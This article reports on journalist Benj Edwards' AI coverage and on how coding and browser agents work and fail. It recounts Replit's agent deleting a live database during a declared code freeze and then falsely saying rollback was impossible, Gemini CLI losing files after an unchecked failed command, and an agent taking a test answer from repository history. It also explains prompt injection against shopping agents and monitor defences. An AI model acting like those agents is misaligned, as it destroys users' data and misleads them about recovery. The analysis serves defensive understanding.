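# Benj Edwards' reporting on AI agents and coding assistant failures

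## Benj Edwards and the AI agents he covered

Benj Edwards is a technology journalist in Raleigh, North Carolina, who covered artificial intelligence for the news site Ars Technica from August 2022 until early 2026. The AI systems in the news mostly made pictures and text when he started, but many could also take actions by the time he left. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, sees the results and continues towards a goal. A coding agent is one that writes code, runs commands and changes files or databases. In July 2025 two coding agents reportedly destroyed their users' data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the cases as *Incident 1178* (Google's Gemini CLI) and *Incident 1152* (the agent of the programming platform Replit). Both raised the question of how much a coding agent should do unsupervised, and Edwards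 had by then been reporting on related questions for more than two years.

### A historian of computing on the AI beat

Benj Edwards was a staff writer and then an associate editor at How-To Geek, a computing-advice site, before Ars Technica hired him. He founded the AI beat at Ars Technica and became its senior AI reporter. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, covered his hiring and later reported his dismissal in *Ars Technica fires reporter for AI-fabricated quotes*.

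Before he covered AI, Edwards wrote about the history of computers and video games. *A Defense of Benj Edwards*, a Set Side B post by a blogger who had followed him since long before he joined Ars Technica, notes that he has run his own site, Vintage Computing and Gaming, since 2005. His essay there, *The PC is Dead* (2025), describes the personal computer as a machine that an individual could own and control completely, and complains that surveillance and copy protection have handed that control to large companies. Although the essay is not about AI agents, it shows that he judges technology by how much control it leaves with the owner. He kept writing about old technology after he took up the AI beat. In a May 2023 post on Vintage Computing and Gaming, he counted 23 pieces on the subject from his first eight months or so at Ars Technica.

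Edwards was early to cover why language models make things up. Microsoft launched its chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, and *Notes from Bing Chat*, by Simon Willison, lists three stories that Edwards wrote within eight days. Willison is an independent researcher and programmer whom Edwards often quoted. The second story, on 10 February, reported that Bing Chat had revealed its secrets under prompt injection, an attack in which someone slips text into a model's input and the model treats it as legitimate instructions. For agents, the dangerous version is text planted in a page or file that the model mistakes for instructions from its user. A few days later, Edwards objected to giving "a superhuman liar the authority of a $1 trillion company", a line that Willison saved on his blog.

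In April 2023 Edwards published a long explainer, *Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up*, which Willison helped to review. It gives the example of GPT-3, which usually continues "Mary had a" with "little lamb" because that sequence occurs so often in its training data. If "In the hospital" comes first, the continuation changes to "baby" or "series of tests". The model produces a likely continuation without checking whether it is true. Edwards uses "confabulation" for plausible but false output that a model presents as fact. He prefers the word to the more common "hallucination" and claims credit for popularising it.

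The same mechanism matters more once a model can act. After a command to save a file, "I saved the file" is a very likely next sentence, even if the disk was full.

### From chatbot to agent

When OpenAI released Operator, its browser-controlling agent, in January 2025, its chief executive Sam Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". Willison (2025), who recorded the definition, called the term notoriously vague, and Altman's version does leave out how the thing works. The additions to a chatbot are actually few. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding agents in real use, describes them as a simple set of tool calls, for editing files, running terminal commands and starting further agents. These calls sit in a loop:

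1. The user states a goal, for example "store the shop's prices in cents instead of dollars".
2. The model produces output. Some of it may be ordinary prose about what to do.
3. Part of the output is a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format and runs the command. The model itself runs nothing.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation: a file's contents, an error message, a count of changed rows.
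5. The model receives the whole conversation again, now one result longer, and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

Willison, writing about OpenAI's API, notes that a developer must maintain the full state of the growing conversation and insert messages with the output of each tool the model requested. In the basic design, only this transcript carries over from one step to the next.

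That is a strength as well as a weakness. Edwards wrote in July 2024 that language models do best with information the user supplies, and a tool result is this kind of information. If a test fails, the error message goes into the transcript and the model can use it in the next attempt. Willison (2025) observed that a model using "tools in a loop" can brute-force any problem that can be set up this way, provided that someone chooses the right tools and defines success properly. He had in mind a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes stay contained.

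The weakness shows when a result is incomplete or the model misreads it. Suppose the shop has 100 products and the agent runs a script to multiply every stored price by 100, but the connection drops after 60. The output ends with "60 rows updated", which looks like success, so the model writes that prices are now in cents. The transcript now contains a false statement, because the other 40 prices were never converted.

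Next the agent changes the shop's web page to divide stored prices by 100. A $20 mug, one of the 40 items whose prices were not converted, now sells for 20 cents. The agent runs the shop's tests, and one fails because it forbids any price under a dollar. If prices really were in cents, the test would most likely be outdated, so the agent rewrites it. All the tests then pass, and the agent reports that the job is finished. Every step after the first was reasonable given what the transcript contained, but each made the original mistake harder to find.

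The remedy is a read-after-write check, which reads the system's state after a change to confirm that the change happened. The check has to be well chosen. Looking at three random products would miss the fault about one time in five, since 60 of the 100 are fine. Querying the database for its lowest price would have exposed the fault immediately.

Long chains would be hard even without this effect. An agent with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each of twenty steps right would complete all twenty only a little more than half the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real software projects, with each request taking many loop steps. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. They completed fewer than two in five without missing a request or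 breaking an earlier test along the way.

Agents did nearly as well building on agent code that had passed verification as on human code, so the problem was unnoticed mistakes that later work relied on, rather than machine-written code itself. Agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work, which counts against the easy fix of having a second agent check the first. A query for the lowest price does not depend on anyone's judgement in that way.

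### What sets an agent's autonomy

The damage an AI agent can do by acting on a false premise depends on what it can access, what it may do without asking, and what its user can undo.

It is easy to underestimate how much an AI agent can access. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, includes the example of a coding agent on a test that asked it to fix a known bug. The tester had set the project back to just before the real fix but left the later history on the disk, and the agent took the answer from there. This spoiled the test, but an agent with access to a production database could do more harm, because a working service depends on that live data.

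Permission is harder to set well, because an agent can fail by asking its user too little or too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* lists both failures, which it calls under-escalation and over-escalation. A user who must approve two hundred harmless commands will probably not read the next one. There is also pressure for agents to ask less. According to figures that *SWE-chat* cites, agents now succeed on half of the coding tasks that take a human 12 hours, and few people want to supervise such a task and approve each step.

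It also matters whether a restriction is set in the chat or in the surrounding software. An instruction in the chat is just more text in the transcript, which the model may not follow, while a block in the software stops the command whatever the model produces. Willison (2026) reposted a case involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through messaging apps. A user had told it to "confirm before acting", then watched it delete their inbox, could not stop it by phone, and had to run to the computer. Replit's agent likewise made its changes during a code freeze, a period when no changes to a system are allowed, but the user had declared the freeze only in words.

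The main tool for undoing an agent's actions is rollback, which returns a system or database to an earlier saved state. It makes a great deal of autonomy tolerable, since an agent can do almost anything to a copy that its owner is willing to throw away. But rollback only restores what the saved state contains. In the shop example, it would restore the price of the mug but not the money lost on mugs already sold, and it would erase any genuine orders that arrived since the last save. A sent email can't be rolled back at all. How autonomous an agent should be therefore depends on what it is working on, since freedom that is harmless in a sandbox is reckless with the only copy of someone's files.

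### Vibe coding and the March 2025 article

In March 2025, Ars Technica published Edwards' *Will the future of software development run on vibes?*, an article about vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to a model and accepting the code without studying it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had coined the term the month before with throwaway weekend projects in mind. He accepted every change and pasted error messages back in until the program ran.

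Willison supplied quotes for the article and later posted the full text he had sent to Edwards. He enjoyed vibe coding and recommended it for prototypes, where the aim is to find out whether an idea can work, but called it "clearly a terrible idea" for production code. He argued that most professional programming consists of changing existing systems, which requires somebody to understand the code. Ideally, he said, developers should understand their code well enough to explain it to somebody else before they put their names to it. If a model wrote every line but a person reviewed, tested and understood the result, Willison did not count it as vibe coding. Two weeks later, Willison (2025) complained in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people had begun to use the term for any code written with AI help.

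Willison himself noted that a prototype that works well enough comes under pressure to go live, which weakens the distinction between prototype and production. A team can therefore end up with a vibe-coded production system without ever deciding to build one.

Later evidence suggests that the understanding he asked for is also hard to maintain. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers then questioned all the students about their code and had them extend it without an agent. The agent improved productivity but harmed understanding. The study covered only students working on one small project, and experienced developers may do better, but the test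 is close to the one Willison proposed.

Willison's position has since shifted. In June 2024, he told Edwards that language models are terrible tools for delegating decisions to, and that this was his red line. Edwards was writing about the Zoom chief executive's plan to send AI "digital twins" to meetings. By May 2026, according to the summary in *Vibe Coding and Agentic Engineering Are Blurring*, Willison found coding agents reliable enough to change how he reviews code, including in production systems, and was uneasy about it. Reading less of an agent's code is a step toward delegating decisions to it, though not the same thing.

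### The documented coverage

Independent pages confirm Edwards' authorship of these pieces on agents and the issues that led up to them:

- February 2023: Bing Chat and prompt injection, in Willison's timeline.
- June 2024: Zoom's "digital twins", on Willison's blog.
- March 2025: vibe coding, also on Willison's blog.
- February 2026: an article, with a co-author, about an AI agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. Ars Technica retracted it, and Talking Biz News connects it to Edwards' dismissal.

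The list is short for more than three years on the beat, partly because most of it depends on one blogger, Willison, who naturally kept the stories that interested or quoted him. None of his 17 posts about Edwards covers Operator or the data losses of July 2025, and the only outside evidence that Edwards wrote Ars Technica's stories on those two subjects is reposted copies. Search listings credit another writer, Samuel Axon, with the site's October 2024 story on Claude's computer use, in which the model controls a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions.

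## Agents that operate a screen: Claude computer use and Operator

Anthropic released computer use for its Claude model on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. Both let a language model work a mouse and keyboard, so it could use the same software as people. This gives the model access to many more services, because almost every shop has a website and very few have a special interface for AI agents. But the model has to work from screenshots, which it can misread.

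No independent page confirms who wrote Ars Technica's stories on the two launches, so neither is good evidence of what Edwards thought about these agents. His documented connection to the subject is through prompt injection, which both developers warned about at launch.

### How Claude operates a computer

Computer use is the ordinary agent loop with a screenshot as the tool result. Anthropic supplied only the model, and Willison (2024) wrote in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that "You provide the computer". The developer's software takes a screenshot and sends it to Claude with the user's request. Claude returns a command, such as a click at a point 640 pixels across and 410 down. The software performs the click and sends back a new screenshot. Anthropic's demonstration ran this in a container, an isolated Linux system on the developer's own machine.

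Claude's new ability was giving screen coordinates. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably give the position of a button in a screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude counts how many pixels the cursor must move, and training it to count accurately was critical. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

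Anthropic advised developers to keep screenshots small to avoid problems with resizing. Resizing could cause misplaced clicks. For example, if software halves the width of a 2,560-pixel-wide screenshot, a button at pixel 1,000 appears at pixel 500. A click at pixel 500 on the real screen would miss the button unless the software converts the coordinate back.

Claude also saw the screen as a series of separate images, which Anthropic compared to a "flipbook," so it missed any notification that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots. It had difficulty scrolling, dragging and zooming too. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session it left a coding task and started looking through photos of Yellowstone National Park.

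### Operator and its hosted browser

OpenAI first released Operator to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Its model, Computer-Using Agent (CUA), combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning that OpenAI developed through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes much the same loop as Claude's, in which the model receives a screenshot, reasons in text about the next step, then clicks, scrolls or types.

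Claude computer use and Operator differed mainly in where they ran. According to *Introducing Operator* (Willison, 2025), Claude needed a container on the user's own hardware, while OpenAI ran a Chrome browser for each user in the cloud. Operator therefore had no direct access to files on the user's computer, though it could act on any website where the user had logged in through it. Claude's access depended on the developer's setup. In Willison's container, it installed software and compiled programs, and on a machine with private documents, it could have accessed those too.

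The two products also differed in when the agent had to stop. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks, and its documentation suggested isolating Claude from sensitive data and actions. Most of the precautions were thus the developer's job. OpenAI built them into the product, as OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) sets out:

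- Operator should ask for approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.
- It hands the browser to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and takes no screenshots of what the user types.
- On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" requires the user to supervise, and pauses the agent when the user leaves the page or becomes inactive.
- It declines banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant.

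Some of these safeguards are more reliable than others. Watch mode pauses the agent regardless of the model's output. Approvals and refusals depend on the model's training, so they sometimes fail. All of them also take up the user's time. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) called the time saved "pretty minimal" once a user had supervised the agent and filled in passwords.

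### The launch scores and a current result

OpenAI tested CUA on three sets of tasks. The comparison column gives the best earlier result from a model that also used the screen, mouse and keyboard.

| Test | What the agent must do | CUA, January 2025 | Best earlier result | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Control a full operating system, such as Ubuntu or Windows | 38.1% | 22.0% | 72.4% |
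| WebArena | Use offline imitations of shops, forums and similar sites | 58.1% | 36.2% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | Use live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps | 87.0% | 56.0% | not given |

The 22.0 percent on OSWorld was Claude's score at its own launch when allowed more steps. With fewer steps it scored 14.9 percent, and the next-best system at the time scored just under 8. The WebVoyager score makes CUA look more dependable than it was. OpenAI noted that most of the benchmark's tasks were relatively simple, and specialised web-browsing agents had already reached 87 percent.

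In OpenAI's own small trials, Operator's success also depended heavily on the user's wording. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts when asked to find a London concert hall for a given day, price and number of guests, and in 8 of 10 when the request gave exact hours and suggested using the site's filters.

OSWorld's makers have since released a revised test, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), so recent results are not directly comparable with the 38.1 percent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists older and newer models on the revised test. OpenAI's computer-use preview model scored about 31 percent in July 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86 percent in August 2026. R&D World (2026) collected similar figures from the developers' own documents: 85.0 percent for Fable 5 and 78.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

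That is above the human score on the original test, but many of the tasks people want to delegate are longer. XLANG Lab later made a harder test with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, even frontier models score low because an agent gets credit only if it passes every checkpoint in a task, and tasks have about 27 on average.

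### A grocery order

Suppose a user in early 2025 asked Operator to buy two tins of tomatoes and a carton of oat milk for under $20.

The model might first misread the screen. The listing says in small type that the tomatoes come in cases of twelve, but the model mistakes a case for a single tin and adds two cases instead of two tins. Misreading was a known weakness. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model almost always copied long strings, such as passkeys for software, by reading them off the screen instead of using copy and paste, and got characters wrong. A pack size is easier to read than a random string, though the model could more easily overlook it.

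The agent doesn't have to ask for confirmation at this point. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. They required confirmation before the final step of a purchase but not before adding items to a cart, which is sensible because removing an item is easy. The next screenshot should be the safeguard, since it lets the model check the result of its action. If the cart shows 24 tins and a total of $45, the model can compare that with the request and correct the order. If the page shows only a small cart icon with the number 3, the model can't see the quantities or the total, so a wrong order can look correct.

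If the model misses the error, the user buys the wrong thing unless they stop the order at the confirmation. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, and the model made 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included a wrong item in a food order, an email to the wrong person, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model with its safeguards asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that needed it. OpenAI (2025) reported 94 percent after moving Operator to its newer o3 model that May, and the new version asked before every financial transaction in the test. So Operator would almost certainly ask the user in this example to confirm before paying.

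It is less certain that the question would help. OpenAI credits confirmations with cutting the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. That is so close to the share of cases in which the model asked that the estimate may be based on the assumption that users catch every error they are shown. But the model that misread the listing also writes the question, so the question can hide the mistake. "Shall I order two tins of tomatoes and the oat milk?" sounds right, and a user who says yes without looking at the cart will get 24 tins. The user has one more chance to notice the total when taking over the browser to enter card details.

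A product review could contain a prompt injection. For example, a review of tomatoes could tell AI agents to change the delivery address, and the model could treat that instruction as part of its task. Edwards reported the same weakness in Bing Chat, but here the model is placing an order. Operator had three defences that might apply. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore such text, a second model monitored the screen and could pause the task, and the final confirmation gave the user a chance to spot the wrong address. Watch mode would probably not help, because OpenAI reserved it for especially sensitive sites.

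Training alone did not stop every attack. OpenAI tried 31 attacks of kinds that had worked on older versions of the model. The model was susceptible to 62 percent of them with no defences and 23 percent after training, although OpenAI considered only one of the remaining cases truly concerning. The monitor did much better, catching all but one of 77 attempts, though these came from OpenAI's own test sessions. After one session turned up new attacks, the monitor caught only 79 percent until OpenAI updated it, which took a day. A new kind of attack would therefore face a monitor that had not yet been updated to catch it.

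The monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. An order might take 30 screens, so if the alarms were independent, a false alarm would interrupt roughly one such order in ten. Willison recorded one case in which Operator paused because the user's own caption for a meme read "I can assist with any user request". Users who see many warnings like this will learn to click past them.

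Willison doubted that OpenAI's defences would hold. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task, enter payment details only at the checkout, and wipe the session straight afterwards. These precautions don't depend on anyone recognising an attack, because an agent can't misuse an account it can't access. Claude's early users had particular reason to isolate it, because Rehberger soon showed that a plain instruction on a web page could get it to download and run a program.

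### What became of the two products

OpenAI merged Operator into a new product, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. The agent could also run commands in a terminal, carry out long research tasks and read from applications such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that prompt injection could do more damage with so many tools available at once. To limit that damage, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted the terminal's network access.

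The new model was safer than the last version of Operator in some respects but not all. In tests without the monitors, it ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for Operator. But it resisted only 67 percent of attacks designed to make it fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75 percent for Operator.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs users to ChatGPT Work, which the company announced on 9 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, explains that ChatGPT Work is two products. One runs in the cloud with its own Chrome browser, and the other can open files and run programs on the user's computer.

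At launch, the cloud browser could do less than Operator. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could not have bought the tomatoes. Voorhees (2026) reported in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* that in late August 2026 OpenAI added a way to use sites that require a login without revealing the password to the model. This protects the password but does not stop an injected instruction from misusing the account once the agent is logged in.

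Agents have become more resistant to prompt injection, but developers still can't ignore it. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, attacks hidden in material an agent reads succeeded about 3 to 4 percent of the time against its GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's older figure of 23 percent came from a different test, so the size of the improvement is unclear. An attack success rate of a few percent may be tolerable for one shopper, but an attacker can leave the same text where thousands of agents will read it.

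Open Magazine's *Computer Control* describes how Claude can now, with permission, take control of a person's own computer and open and close applications. This also brings Anthropic's product closer to its users' data.

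## How Gemini CLI and Replit's agent destroyed data

Ars Technica covered the two data losses of July 2025 in a single article. Reposted copies list Edwards as its author. Independent reports give enough detail to reconstruct both incidents. Replit's agent deleted a live business database during a code freeze, and the user later recovered the data. A few days later, Google's Gemini CLI lost a folder of files while handling a routine request, and the user apparently never got them back.

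### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs from the command line. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was comparing it with Anthropic's Claude Code. He called himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of his files to 21 July.

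Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". A news report archived as the AI Incident Database's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was in. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
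2. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, so there was no new folder.
3. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and ran a command to move the files into it.
4. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. It looked for the files in the folder that had never existed, then told him that it had lost his data.

Gupta's explanation for the loss is that the Windows move command does two jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file inside. If nothing with that name exists, the command treats the name as a new name for the file. Suppose the folder contains app.py, budget.xlsx and notes.txt, and the agent moves each of them to a missing folder called "archive":

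- The first move turns app.py into a file called "archive".
- The second turns budget.xlsx into "archive" and overwrites the contents of app.py.
- The third turns notes.txt into "archive" and overwrites the budget.

Only the notes file remains, with the wrong name and no extension. If the agent receives no error message, all three moves look successful.

### Doubts about the overwriting

This explanation may be wrong. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and that AI had helped him write the analysis, according to a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage. He cited Microsoft's documentation for the renaming, but Microsoft's page on the move command does not cover missing folders. According to that page, the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands).

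The agent was using this version of the command. According to Gemini CLI's *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* documentation, on Windows the tool passed each command to cmd.exe, the older Command Prompt. It is unclear from Microsoft's page whether a command passed this way counts as a script. If it does not, Windows should have asked for permission before the second file replaced the first.

Hacker News users who knew Windows disagreed with Gupta and with one another. One wrote that the command cannot move several files to a single name. Another wrote that it creates the missing folder. A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, and that the output Gupta posted showed no such file.

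The shell makes a large difference. Microsoft's *Move-Item* page covers PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, and describes almost exactly this mistake. The first file takes the missing folder's name, and the next move produces an error. For the three files in the example, the accounts give these results:

| Account | What happens without the folder | Files that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's analysis | Each file takes the same name and overwrites the last | 1 |
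| A Hacker News user, on Command Prompt | Windows refuses to move several files to one name | 3 |
| Microsoft, on PowerShell | The first file is renamed, then an error stops the next from overwriting it | 3 |

The incident record describes Gupta's log as a PowerShell conversation, but that may only refer to the window in which he started Gemini CLI. Google has since changed the tool, which now uses PowerShell on Windows, according to the *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* documentation. The same mistake should therefore be less destructive today, unless the agent uses the option to force overwriting.

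How the files disappeared is therefore unsettled. Why mkdir failed is also unknown, although one Hacker News user suspected that the new folder's location was outside the area where Gemini CLI could write. The claim that the command "likely failed silently" comes from the model's own apology. The common account of this incident, which began with an AI system's false assumption, thus relies heavily on text that AI systems wrote.

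### Where a check would have stopped the loss

The agent should do the read-after-write check between creating the folder and moving the files, by listing the parent folder's contents after mkdir. If "archive" is missing, the transcript will show that, and the model can try again or ask the user while all three files are still in their original location. Checking after the move would have been too late because, by Gupta's account, one command had already overwritten two of the three files.

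Gemini CLI received some feedback even without such a check. Its shell tool returns an exit code, a number that indicates whether a command succeeded, and the documentation advises checking it. If mkdir returned an error code, the model overlooked it, but if the command failed silently, only checking the disk would have revealed the problem.

The agent may also have been unable to look outside the project folder with its usual tools. It said in its apology that security restrictions prevented such a search, yet it had just tried to move files there. An agent should not write to a place it cannot read, because it cannot check the result.

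A more careful move command would have helped too. A Hacker News user showed that if the destination ends in a backslash, Windows treats it as a folder. If that folder doesn't exist, Windows reports an error and moves nothing, so the agent would not have lost any files even with the same false assumption.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin is a technology investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze with the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

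The agent then told Lemkin that rollback could not work. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* quotes the agent's claim to have "destroyed all database versions" and adds that this claim nearly prevented the recovery. The claim was false, and according to Fortune, Lemkin recovered the data manually.

Many reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. That explanation is generated text and poor evidence of the cause. Lemkin had asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and a language model is likely to answer such a question with a confession. The agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been building the app for only nine days. It was also wrong about whether a rollback would work,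 which it could have tested.

A transcript can still help establish what happened, but not why the agent did it. If it records an empty query followed by a destructive command, those events happened in that order. One Hacker News user suggested testing a model's explanations by writing a false history into its transcript and asking why it did those things. In that user's experience, the model invents a reason for actions it never took.

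The same caution applies to the word "cover-up" in SFist's headline, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The agent did produce fabricated data and false reports. But Tom's Hardware describes an email with false or half-true statements from before the ninth day, when there was not yet a deletion for Lemkin to discover. Confabulation explains such output without assuming that the agent planned to hide anything.

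### Instructions and permissions

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and each probably made a forbidden command less likely, but none made it impossible. Even if a model obeyed such an instruction 99.9 percent of the time, an agent with 1,000 independent opportunities to break it would have about a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once.

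A database can enforce such a limit itself. If the owner gives the agent an account that can read records but not delete them, the database rejects any delete command the agent sends.

Lemkin had no such option for the freeze as a whole. SaaStr writes that enforcing a true code freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture" and that all vibe coding platforms have this problem.

Enforced rules also have gaps, particularly when they list what an agent may not do. Gemini CLI lets users block commands by name, such as rm, which deletes files on Linux and macOS. Google warns in its documentation that one such setting relies on simple text matching, is easy to bypass and "is not a security mechanism". It recommends instead listing the commands an agent may use. In Gupta's case, a ban on every delete command would still have left the move command available.

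### Two different failures

The Gemini agent was trying to do what Gupta had asked, with access that the task required. It lost the files because it acted on a false assumption about the disk. A read-only account would have prevented the loss, but it would also have kept the agent from moving any files.

The main fault in the Replit case was that the agent could change live data during development, with only Lemkin's instructions to prevent this. A read-after-write check would have confirmed the deletion afterward but could not have prevented it.

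The Replit agent's false claim about rollback resembles the Gemini failure, however, because in both cases an agent treated an untested statement about the system as true. Lemkin could test the claim by trying the rollback, and he had little to lose because the agent had already told him that the data was gone.

The lost data could be recovered only if copies had been saved. Replit kept earlier states of the project, so a wrong statement from the agent could delay recovery but did not destroy the copies. Several Hacker News users were surprised that Gupta seemed to have neither a backup nor Git, the standard tool for keeping earlier versions of code.

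### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Within days he announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode.

The separate databases address the cause most directly. Replit apps had previously used one database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit blog post excerpted by PulseAugur. The new arrangement gives each app two, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that it was in beta. According to Replit's *Development and production* documentation, an app finds its database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the live database in the published app.

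The same delete command would therefore have emptied a test database and left Lemkin's executive records alone, whether or not the agent remembered the freeze. Even with the separation, a user can still publish faulty code that damages live data.

Better rollback would have helped only after the deletion. SaaStr describes a one-click restore that covers code, files, the conversation with the agent and the state of the database. But rollback already existed. Replit told users in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reversed "any database changes", as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reported. Lemkin lacked correct advice about it. According to TechTarget, Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and by 1 August Replit (2025) had given it access to the full documentation. That should make a false claim about rollback less likely,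 though a model can still misstate a document it has access to.

The planning-only mode, which Replit released as Plan Mode, lets a user discuss a project without the agent changing any code. It would have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had used it throughout the freeze and the software had withheld every tool that could change the database. The mode would have let the team keep asking questions during the freeze, but SaaStr said it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". To resume building, a user has to leave the mode, and the agent can then make changes again.

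### Were the users at fault?

Some readers blamed the users. One Hacker News commenter compared coding agents to rockets that explode repeatedly during development, and was bewildered that anyone would connect an agent to a live database. Others noted that Gupta had asked Gemini CLI to work outside its project folder, which the tool's restrictions were supposed to prevent, and had not turned on its optional sandbox.

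Willison, posting in the same thread under the username simonw, put much of the burden on users, who he said need to know how to run agents so that "their mistakes won't actually matter". He added that the tools do little to help. Another user replied that a sandbox alone would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were inside the project folder. A backup would have saved them. Gupta had used a separate folder for his experiments, which limited what he could lose.

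The objection is weaker against Lemkin than it first appears, because Replit provided only one database, so he could not have protected his live data by having the agent work in a separate development database. SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and answers that the team never imagined the development and live databases would be the same. An experienced developer might have checked, but Replit sells its product to people who are not developers. Masad also put the responsibility on the platform when he said the deletion should never be possible.

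Lemkin is easier to fault for believing what the agent told him about rollback, and he has accepted that criticism. He told Fortune that "the same things would have happened" if he had known then what he had since learned, but that he would have challenged the agent's account and found out it was wrong. On this view, a better-informed user could have shortened the crisis but not prevented the deletion. He called Replit's changes "good, important steps on a journey" and said that vibe-coded apps were not yet ready for many commercial uses.

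In its article on the incident, SaaStr advised businesses to keep vibe coding to prototypes and less important apps, and to use traditional development for critical systems. Lemkin himself soon went beyond prototypes. SaaStr's *Vibe Coding* page reports that he built more than ten production apps in 125 days, and that people had used them over 750,000 times. SaaStr says that by 2026 an agent called 10K had taken over marketing for SaaStr's annual conference, where Lemkin appeared with Masad.

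## What Edwards concluded about autonomy, and his own error with an AI tool

About a month after Gemini CLI and Replit's agent destroyed their users' data, Edwards described language models as "intelligence without agency" in a passage that Willison (2025) saved on 30 August. The passage is the closest thing on record to Edwards' general view of AI agents.

Independent sources do not record what Edwards concluded in his July article on the two incidents. *Vibe coding, liability, and prototyping* (2025), a blog post about the article, instead discusses who is liable when a vibe-coded application deletes data. It lists the platform, the company that trained the model, the user and the user's employer. It does not list the model itself, and Edwards gives a reason for leaving it out in his August passage.

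### Intelligence without agency

Edwards called his idea "vox sine persona", Latin for voice without person. He wrote that the voice comes from "no one at all", and is not even the collective voice of many people. He therefore seems to use "agency" to mean being someone who can take responsibility for their words. An AI agent only has to take actions towards a goal, so it can lack agency in his sense without contradiction.

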